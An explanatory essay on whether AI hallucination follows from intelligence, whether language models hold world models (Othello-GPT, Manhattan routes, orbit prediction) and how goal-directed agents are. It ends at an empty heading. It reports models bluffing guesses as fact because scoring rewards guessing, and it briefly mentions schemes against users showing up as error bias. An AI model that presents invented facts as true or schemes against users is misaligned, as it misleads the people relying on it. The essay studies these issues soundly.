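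McCarthy was less certain than either side. He did not think AI had to imitate people, but he thought nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to humans.

### Testing the necessity claim

The necessity claim needs an argument that connects intelligence to false statements. A reasonable version would be:

1. Every intelligent system meets questions that it cannot answer with certainty.
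2. Its best guesses at the answers are sometimes false.
3. It presents those guesses as facts.
4. The more intelligent it is, the more often this happens.

Uncertainty is hard to avoid under any of the definitions. Legg and Hutter's agent starts without knowing which environment it is in. Chollet goes further and thinks a program cannot show any ability to generalise if it never faces uncertainty, as when it plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game.

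Intelligent guesses can also be false. In the game with two fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is wrong half the time. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner offers someone twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Saying "yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth an intelligent person will say "yes" again. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent person who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Saying "yes" is still the more intelligent choice, given the information available.

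The argument wrongly treats a guess as an assertion. A player who says "probably one head" has made the same guess as one who says "it will be one head", but only the second has stated a falsehood when two heads come up. None of the six definitions requires a system to leave out the "probably", so an intelligent system must sometimes guess wrong but does not have to hallucinate.

The last premise, that the problem grows with intelligence, has no general support either. A system that guesses better makes fewer errors unless it also attempts more questions, and researchers have to test it to find out whether it does.

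### The well-informed bluffer

The difference between guessing and asserting also explains how a system could become more intelligent while saying more false things, even if intelligence includes an accurate picture of the world. Like a person, a system could know more and still bluff more, presenting guesses as fact.

Suppose visitors ask a tour guide in her first year 100 questions about the city. She answers 50 correctly and says she doesn't know the rest. Ten years later, after much reading, she knows 80 of the answers. She has also noticed that visitors tip better if she always has an answer, so she makes up the other 20, two of which happen to be true.

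| | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers she knows | 50 | 80 |
| True answers she gives | 50 | 82 |
| False answers she gives | 0 | 18 |
| Times she says "I don't know" | 50 | 0 |

Her understanding of the city has improved, but she now says 18 false things where she used to say none. If she remembers which stories she made up, her beliefs are still accurate, including her beliefs about what she doesn't know. If she comes to believe the stories, she has 18 false beliefs, and her understanding is worse than it would have been without the bluffing. Either way, she still knows far more than she did in her first year.

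If intelligence means only understanding, she has become more intelligent and less reliable. If it means reaching goals, bluffing may add to her intelligence if she wants tips, but it would count against her if she wanted a good reputation and visitors checked her stories. Her better knowledge didn't cause the false answers in either case. If she had learned the same 30 facts and kept admitting what she didn't know, she would still have given no false answers.

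Language models show a similar gap between what they have learned and what they say. The small GPT-5 model gave far more wrong answers when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, even though it had learned the same things. The comparison doesn't require an intention to deceive, but it assumes that a model represents something beyond the sentence it produces. The internal features for familiar and unfamiliar names are at least limited evidence for this assumption.

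If being intelligent includes being honest about what you know, then a bluffing guide isn't being intelligent. But the necessity claim is then false by definition, and measurements of hallucination have no bearing on it.

### What each definition leaves of the claim

Under the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, the necessity claim is contradictory at the top of the scale, because a system that scores 100% must, by definition, hallucinate on fewer than 5% of SimpleQA questions. Below the top, a higher score can come with more or less hallucination. GPT-5, for example, scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, although neither earned any points for avoiding hallucination.

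Intelligence means reaching goals in McCarthy's definition, in Legg and Hutter's, and in the steering half of Yudkowsky and Soares's. Under these definitions, an intelligent system may or may not give false answers, depending on its goals and what its environment rewards. Legg and Hutter's definition allows an agent to be wrong about part of its environment and still behave perfectly, as long as that part doesn't affect its reward.

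Legg and Hutter's definition does support a weak version of the claim. An agent that never guessed would lose reward wherever guessing raises the expected score, as it did in the quiz that gave credit only for right answers. The agent with the highest possible score must therefore be able to guess, and perhaps to bluff. This theoretical agent, called AIXI, always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, so it would abstain wherever false answers were penalized enough to make guessing the worse choice. Its hallucination rate would depend on its environment, and in a suitable one it could be close to zero.

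If intelligence means understanding without goals, the claim that intelligence necessarily brings hallucination could be true only of systems that also make assertions. A highly capable Scientist AI that gave only well-calibrated probabilities would be a counterexample. Bengio and his co-authors have proposed such a system. A proposal is weaker evidence than a system we can test, but anyone who defends the claim has to explain why nobody could ever build this one.

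Under Chollet's definition, the link between intelligence and hallucination is an empirical question, because faster learning does not imply more false statements or fewer. Testing it would require giving fast and slow learners the same starting knowledge and the same practice, then counting each one's errors and abstentions. None of the comparisons between released chatbots comes close to this.

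### What "smarter" means in headlines

In headlines about AI, "smarter" usually means that a newer model scored higher than an older one on tests of mathematics, programming or science, or on a leaderboard that combines several such tests. Headlines rarely use any of the definitions above.

A high score is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers or from millions of practice games. The same problem arises when developers train chatbots on questions similar to those in a test. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking for this by rewording the questions or using different ones of the same kind.

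McCarthy expected a computer's score on human IQ tests to be only weakly related to its usefulness. Test scores can also leave out hallucination. For example, a model's score on a mathematics leaderboard could rise for years without any test of whether the model invents facts about people, books or court cases.

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers can make hallucination look like intelligence. The small GPT-5 model would have ranked higher on such a leaderboard when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. But on a test that subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the same instruction would have lowered its score from about −5 to about −55.

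In 2025, headlines said that smarter models hallucinate more. If "smarter" only means scoring higher on tests, the evidence is that OpenAI's o3 scored higher than o1 on several difficult tests and gave more false answers about people. These results don't show whether o3 understood the world better, learned new skills faster, or was better at reaching goals.

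## Whether chatbots understand the world

Several definitions of intelligence include an accurate picture of the world, and critics often treat hallucination as proof that chatbots lack one. Whether they are right depends on what counts as understanding. Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa uses a criterion that experiments can test. According to Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, he looks for a stable world model that still works in unfamiliar conditions. A world model is an internal picture of how things are arranged and behave.

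A system with a model of the world should predict correctly in unfamiliar cases and give consistent answers about the same situation, however people describe it. Vafa's example of an unfamiliar case is stacking a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass in a sensible order. Chatbots get this right, although the question was presumably never in their training text.

Some philosophers think understanding requires more than this. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen thinks that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world", as a person who says "It's raining" usually knows how rain feels. A chatbot could pass every test of prediction and consistency and still lack understanding in Chen's sense, so experiments on what models do can only settle the narrower question of whether they pass those tests.

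### The octopus

The best-known argument against the view that chatbots understand the world is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*, by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other.

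The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out a useful reply. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language.

The example is persuasive partly because the octopus has little to learn from. A chatbot's training text is full of descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons, and many chatbots also process images. But the argument is meant to hold for any amount of text, and leading researchers disagree about whether it does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes both sides in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language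 alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said a year later that a network has to learn a world model to predict text well.

### Directions without a map

Sutskever's claim is easier to test in a small world that researchers know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented the streets of Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of road. They trained language models from scratch on journeys, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and never showed the models a map.

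One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. When given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. Of the first model's routes, 97% were the shortest possible.

Valid directions are weaker evidence that a model has learned a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A better test has to check sequences of moves, not just the next one.

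They therefore compared pairs of routes. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, every continuation possible after one is possible after the other. A model passes this "compression" test if it accepts the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different corners or have different destinations, a "distinction" test measures how many of the real differences in possible continuations the model detects. In a third experiment, they added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left the destination within reach.

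| Training routes | Compression | Differences detected | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths in traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path model's training routes averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of its routes would have included one. Almost a third of its routes failed, so it seems to have got lost nearly every time it had to take a detour.

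Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's directions implied. Their method added a false street only when no real one fitted. The map still had streets that left a corner in one direction and ran in another, and many that could exist only as flyovers. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the model's map. The model's map came from harder journeys, on which about a fifth of its routes were invalid, although the press often pairs the map with the figure of 99% valid routes. Maps from more typical journeys looked similar.

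The random-walk model supports the sceptics less than its map suggests. It handled detours well, and its compression score depends on a cut-off. The main test counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability of at least 1%. With a cut-off of 0.01%, the model's compression score was 79%, and it still detected 97% of the real differences. The shortest-path model remained poor on both measures. What a model learns about the streets therefore depends heavily on its training routes. Random walks constantly show how to recover from a wrong turn, which shortest routes seldom do.

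Later work has improved the shortest-path result only slightly. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict up to eight turns ahead and to keep their internal predictions close to the states that the true route produces. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the share of valid routes from 99.3% to 99.8%, compression from 10.8% to 14.3%, and success with 1% detours from 69.2% to 73.3%.

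### Planets without gravity

A second study tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them, and scientists used the same law to solve many other problems.

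Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a language model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its error in predicting positions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet would stay where it was. They then gave the model a small number of true forces and trained it to predict the rest. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough.

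Its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of these predictions, and none was Newton's. In one of these laws, the force depended only on a mass, not on distance. The task was possible, because the program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true positions, speeds and masses.

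Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each chatbot received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor. All three can state Newton's law when asked, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The trial tested whether they would recognise a familiar law in unlabelled data, which many people who passed physics at school might fail to do.

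Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give a good reply to the main experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*. They trace part of the failure to how the original model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and the model started training with no information that neighbouring tokens represented neighbouring places. The researchers instead gave new models the coordinates as plain numbers, with some noise added during training, and looked for physical quantities in the models' internal activity.

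The results depended on how many earlier positions a model was given. With 100, its activity matched the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the match was almost perfect for the force (0.999) and weaker for the ellipse. The first model had in effect learned Kepler's account, and the second something closer to Newton's. The simulated world was easier than the original, with a sun that never moved and always had the same gravity. Still, a model that has not learned Newton's law may have learned another real regularity, and Kepler's ellipses showed considerable understanding.

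### Jagged intelligence

The taxi and orbit models were small and covered only those subjects. The sceptics' best evidence that chatbots don't understand the world is their inconsistency. Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do very well on some problems and fail on others that look just as easy. People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones.

Her main example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, so the answer is 190, but a solver who subtracts the five gets 185. The Yale Review reports that every model tested did substantially worse with such additions. A system that subtracts the small kiwis may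 have learned that the numbers in word problems are usually meant to be used, without learning what the problem describes.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in the chatbots of 2024. They gave the models clues about how three people were arranged in three seats. GPT-4 always solved the puzzle when the clues determined everyone's seat. They then gave it two differently worded sets of clues that allowed exactly the same arrangements, and asked whether further statements were possible. GPT-4's answers matched on every statement in only 21% of cases. The measure is strict, because one mismatch in up to five statements counted as a failure. A model whose answers differed on about 27% of statements would get the same score.

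These results are old for this field, and newer models do much better on comparable tasks, though they still fail on harder ones. In *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.5 made almost no errors on the chess questions, most of which GPT-4o got wrong. But it still often mispredicted the effects of actions in the grid games, and false background information led GPT-5.2 to miss many science questions it otherwise answered correctly.

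### A board inside a language model

The case for understanding rests largely on what researchers have found inside models. The classic experiment used Othello, a board game in which a player traps the opponent's discs between their own and flips them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, such as "E3". The model received no rules, no picture of a board, and no information about which squares were adjacent.

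After training, the model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it had not memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board in the network's internal activity. They used probes, small programs that learn to predict some fact from that activity, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about a quarter of squares when used on an untrained copy of the network, so most of the information came from what the network had learned.

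In the most important step, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activity during a game until the probe read one disc as black instead of white, without changing the list of moves. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the internal board helps to cause the model's moves.

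Others have since simplified and extended the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, which let them edit its record of the board by simple addition. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

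Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one model on two versions of Othello that differed only in the names of the squares, which were scrambled in the second. The model's internal boards for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Applying a single rotation to one set of values at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random data treated the same way. The model had apparently learned the structure of the board regardless of what the squares were called.

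Othello-GPT shows that training on form alone can produce a usable picture of what the form describes, as if the octopus had worked out what the island was like from the messages. Othello is a very favourable case, though, because the list of moves determines the board completely, while no amount of text could determine every fact about a real bear.

### Reading a model and changing it

These two methods, called probing and intervention, support different conclusions. A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. Similarly, a mechanic can estimate a car's mileage from the wear on its tyres, but the odometer doesn't use that wear, so fitting new tyres wouldn't change its reading. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information by changing it and checking whether the output changes as it should.

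A probe identified the current intersection from the shortest-path taxi model's activity 91% of the time, although the model passed the compression test for only 10% of places. According to Chawla and colleagues, a common working definition of a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the world behind the data. The taxi model comes close to having a world model by that definition, but it has a very poor one by Vafa's criterion, because it cannot use what it represents once the route changes. Some of the disagreement about whether language models have world models is about which of these standards to apply.

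Larger language models also hold information about the real world. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the approximate locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama 2 models. The locations formed a rough map of the world, although nobody had trained the models on maps. A probe alone cannot show whether a model uses that map when it answers a question about geography.

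Interventions on chatbots have given some evidence that the models use their internal representations to produce answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore combining two facts through an intermediate step, not simply recalling a stored sentence.

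A successful intervention shows that a model uses a representation for the task at hand, but not that the representation is complete or useful for anything else. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the full board, the boards often contained errors yet allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models seemed to keep as much of the board as they needed to continue the game. The training games mattered here too. In the 2024 study, Othello-GPT scored 98% for compression when trained on random games and 0% when trained on championship games, although both versions nearly always made legal moves.

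Together, these experiments rule out the sceptics' strongest claim, that predicting text can produce only surface statistics. They also show that good predictions do not guarantee a coherent picture of the world. How much a chatbot understands has to be tested subject by subject, because it may differ greatly between chess and the streets of a city.

### From false answers to a lack of understanding

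Many people take a shorter route to a verdict. A chatbot hallucinates, they argue, so it understands nothing. Written out, the argument has these steps:

1. The chatbot sometimes presents falsehoods about a subject as facts.
2. A system that understood the subject would not do so.
3. Therefore, the chatbot does not understand the subject.

The first step is true of every current chatbot. The conclusion covers only one subject, so the claim that chatbots understand nothing would need further support, such as similar failures in every other subject. The main problem is the second step, because people who clearly understand a subject also say false things about it with confidence.

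Some patients with damaged memories confabulate. A hospital patient who is asked what they did yesterday may describe a trip to the office and believe it. The story is false, but it usually shows a sound grasp of what offices are and how people get to them. The patient's memory has failed, and so has the process that checks what it produces.

Healthy people also remember things that never happened. In an experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995), people listened to lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later recalled hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. They made this mistake because they understood the words, since somebody who had memorised the sounds without knowing English would have had no reason to add "sleep".

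These comparisons show that confident falsehoods are compatible with understanding. They don't show that chatbots understand anything, because our evidence that the patients and listeners understand comes from plenty of other sources. They also don't show that the errors are equally harmless. Mitchell points out that chatbots summarise nonexistent books as confidently as real ones, and a healthy reader rarely does that.

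The rate of hallucination is also a poor measure of understanding because it depends on the instructions a model is given. The small GPT-5 model gave far more wrong answers when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, but that instruction cannot have made its representation of the world less accurate.

Some kinds of falsehood are much better evidence than others about whether a chatbot understands the world. An error is useful evidence if a system with a good model of the subject could have avoided it without knowing more facts.

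| Falsehood | Could understanding alone have prevented it? | Evidence against understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong birthday for a stranger | No, since nothing else about a person reveals the date | None |
| An invented but plausible book title | No, since no principle determines which titles exist | Little |
| 185 kiwis instead of 190 | Yes, since the size of a kiwi does not affect the count | Strong, if such errors are frequent |
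| Different verdicts on two descriptions of the same seating | Yes, since both allow the same arrangements | Strong |
| A street that leaves a corner going north-west and runs east | Yes, since no street can do this | Strong |

When a model gives a random date as someone's birthday instead of answering "I don't know," it fails to judge or report its own knowledge, even though features for unfamiliar names may have been active inside it. It may still understand birthdays perfectly well, and the dates it invents are nearly always real days of the year.

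Inconsistent answers can come from ignorance as well as confusion. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai because it had no stored date, and each answer was possible. If it had given two of the dates in one reply as both correct, it would have shown that it did not understand that a person has only one birthday. The seating puzzles are closer to this second case, since the clues contained all the information the model needed.

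A single impossible statement may also be a slip, as it might be for a person. To check, researchers can reword the question, ask the model to review its answer or, as in the taxi study, compare its errors with random ones. An error that persists through all these tests is good evidence of a faulty world model. If the error disappears, the model probably had the right picture and failed to use it.

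A high rate of wrong answers on tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience mainly shows that a chatbot hasn't memorized some facts and tends to guess. Better tests of whether it understands a subject add a detour to a route, reword a puzzle or include an irrelevant detail in a math problem.

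## Whether chatbots act toward goals, and which goal a false answer serves

McCarthy and several others define intelligence as requiring the ability to achieve goals, so by their definitions a chatbot that only modeled the world, however accurately, would not be intelligent. Goals also matter for hallucination, because a more capable system might give more false answers if they help it reach some goal, but should give fewer if they are failures to reach its goal.

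### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a winner of the Turing Award, thinks that language models have no goals in the world. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and endorsed McCarthy's definition. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A language model learns from examples of what people wrote, so it learns to imitate people.
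2. It can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen in the world after it says something.
3. Without a goal, nothing makes one reply better than another, so there is no right thing for it to say.
4. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so a system without goals is not intelligent.

The third step matters for hallucination because, if Sutton is right, a false sentence is a mistake only by the standards of the people who read it.

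Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a real goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. That seems right about pretraining, where the training text is fixed in advance. A model can't change what comes next, so it can reduce its errors only by predicting better.

Patel's other reply is stronger. Developers also train models by reward, and one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it seems to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but argued that mathematics is a special case because a system has to learn how the physical world behaves from experience.

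This concession weakens his third step considerably. Once developers reward correct answers, some replies are better than others by the training's own standard. This also holds outside mathematics, since Wei and colleagues used rewards to train models on ordinary factual questions. Sutton's description fits a model with only pretraining much better than it fits a reasoning model.

Sutton also objects that language models stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he points out that a model's weights, its adjustable values, never change while people use it. Javed, who founded a company with him, mentions partial exceptions at Cursor, which updates some of its programming models from the behaviour of many users. By Chollet's definition, being unable to learn seriously limits a system's intelligence. But it doesn't show that the system lacks a goal, since Deep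 Blue played chess to win without learning during the game.

McCarthy's definition also doesn't specify whose goals count. An architect who designs a house to a client's wishes uses intelligence to achieve someone else's goal. A chatbot might likewise count as intelligent even if all its goals came from developers and users.

### Predictor, character and agent

People disagree partly because "language model" can mean a pretrained predictor, the assistant character that post-training produces, or an agent that uses tools over many steps, and the word "goal" fits some of these much better than others.

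If the pretrained model had the goal of making its predictions accurate, it would have a reason to steer conversations toward predictable text. Pretraining never rewards such steering, so Sutton's argument is most convincing for the pretrained model.

The assistant is a character in the text that the network writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, made up a sport for Michael Batkin when it was just continuing a text, but not when it wrote as the assistant. The character has goals in roughly the way Sherlock Holmes does. Readers can predict what Holmes will do from his aim of solving the case, without believing that the page itself wants anything. Users can likewise predict many of a chatbot's replies by assuming that the assistant aims to help. The assistant has a slightly stronger claim to having goals than Holmes does, because rewards shaped its behaviour and its replies affect real people.

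A character can also know more than the network that writes it. A novelist can write a brilliant surgeon without knowing surgery, as long as the details only have to sound right. A network that writes an expert assistant has the same limitation whenever a user asks for a detail the network never learned.

An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, which the model can use to choose its next action. Researchers can test whether an agent has a goal by putting an obstacle in its way and checking whether it finds another route to the same outcome. They can call that outcome a goal without assuming that the agent has feelings or wishes.

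### How fully models use their abilities

An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

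A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than random actions.

The tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is typically off by 0.2 cm.

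Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose that when measuring is its only task, a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. Another model might measure so poorly that it could average only 16 cm. If its towers reach that average, it scores 1, although they are shorter than the first model's.

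Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height.

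The models ranked in a similar order across the tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly stable property of a model. It was also distinct from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers as instructed, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

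A low score doesn't prove that a model has no goals. Developers may have rewarded short replies and quick completion, which conflict with patient measuring. The study also used only one simple environment and models that are now old. Still, it shows that a model can register a doubt and fail to act on it, much as the reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* expressed uncertainty and then answered anyway.

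A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings to test whether its behaviour still fitted its goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. But irrelevant features that looked like goals also influenced its behaviour. The agent was therefore goal-directed, though less firmly than its instructions required.

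### Whether errors follow a pattern

A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. One that pursues no stable goal should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study errors, usually by giving a model the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average:

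error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The table applies a version with squared errors to three imaginary models. Each answers one multiple-choice question 30 times, and whenever a model is wrong, it picks the same wrong option.

| Correct answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
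| 27 of 30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, because its few mistakes differ from its usual answer. A high value therefore doesn't mean a model behaves erratically overall.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy.

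Even this comparison leaves another explanation open. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one plausible answer, while longer arguments can lead to several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, even if the model stayed just as consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

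In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objected that the paper emphasised the exceptions, pointing out that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments. He added that bias can come from a lack of ability as easily as from a wrong goal. For example, a model that always names the same wrong capital may have learned the wrong city. The researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, argued that the study does allow for a system that schemes against its users, because such scheming would show up as bias.

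The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that errors vary more on longer tasks, but little evidence that intelligence itself makes behaviour less consistent.

Both variance and bias matter when a model invents facts. DeepSeek-V3 varied the dates it invented for Adam Kalai's birthday, but it systematically supplied one. Hägele and colleagues allow for this kind of habit, saying that part of a model's bias can come from a training objective that differs from what the developers intended. They expect this part to dominate wherever the objective is badly specified. A plausible example of such an objective is a reward that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

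### Long tasks and unstated goals

An agent that loses track of its goal will usually fail at a long task, so the length of the tasks it completes is indirect evidence of goal-directedness. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which may be very different from the time the agent takes.

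In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or longer. In March, METR (2026) wrote that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people had probably inflated the horizons of the most capable models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

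Independent checks support the trend in time horizons more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that equal multiples differ in difficulty, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

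Agents do less well on real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates for October 2026. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which agents succeed half the time would therefore be a few hours, well below 16. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from such figures that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do, because real work is messier than tasks that a program can mark. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two measures use different tasks and different standards of success.

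METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models are still weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Agents seem to pursue a goal most effectively when somebody has defined success precisely, which is also when developers can reward them most easily.

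Testing Sutton's complaint that language models don't figure out what to do requires a task without a stated goal. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC benchmarks, puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must discover what counts as success. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the test. With software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, it scored 99.9%.

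These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only imitate what people do in familiar situations. They don't show that GPT-6 Astra has goals of its own, since the designers built a goal into every environment and the model had to find it. The difference between the scores suggests that an agent's ability to pursue a goal depends a good deal on the software around the model.

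### The lawyer's brief and the student's guess

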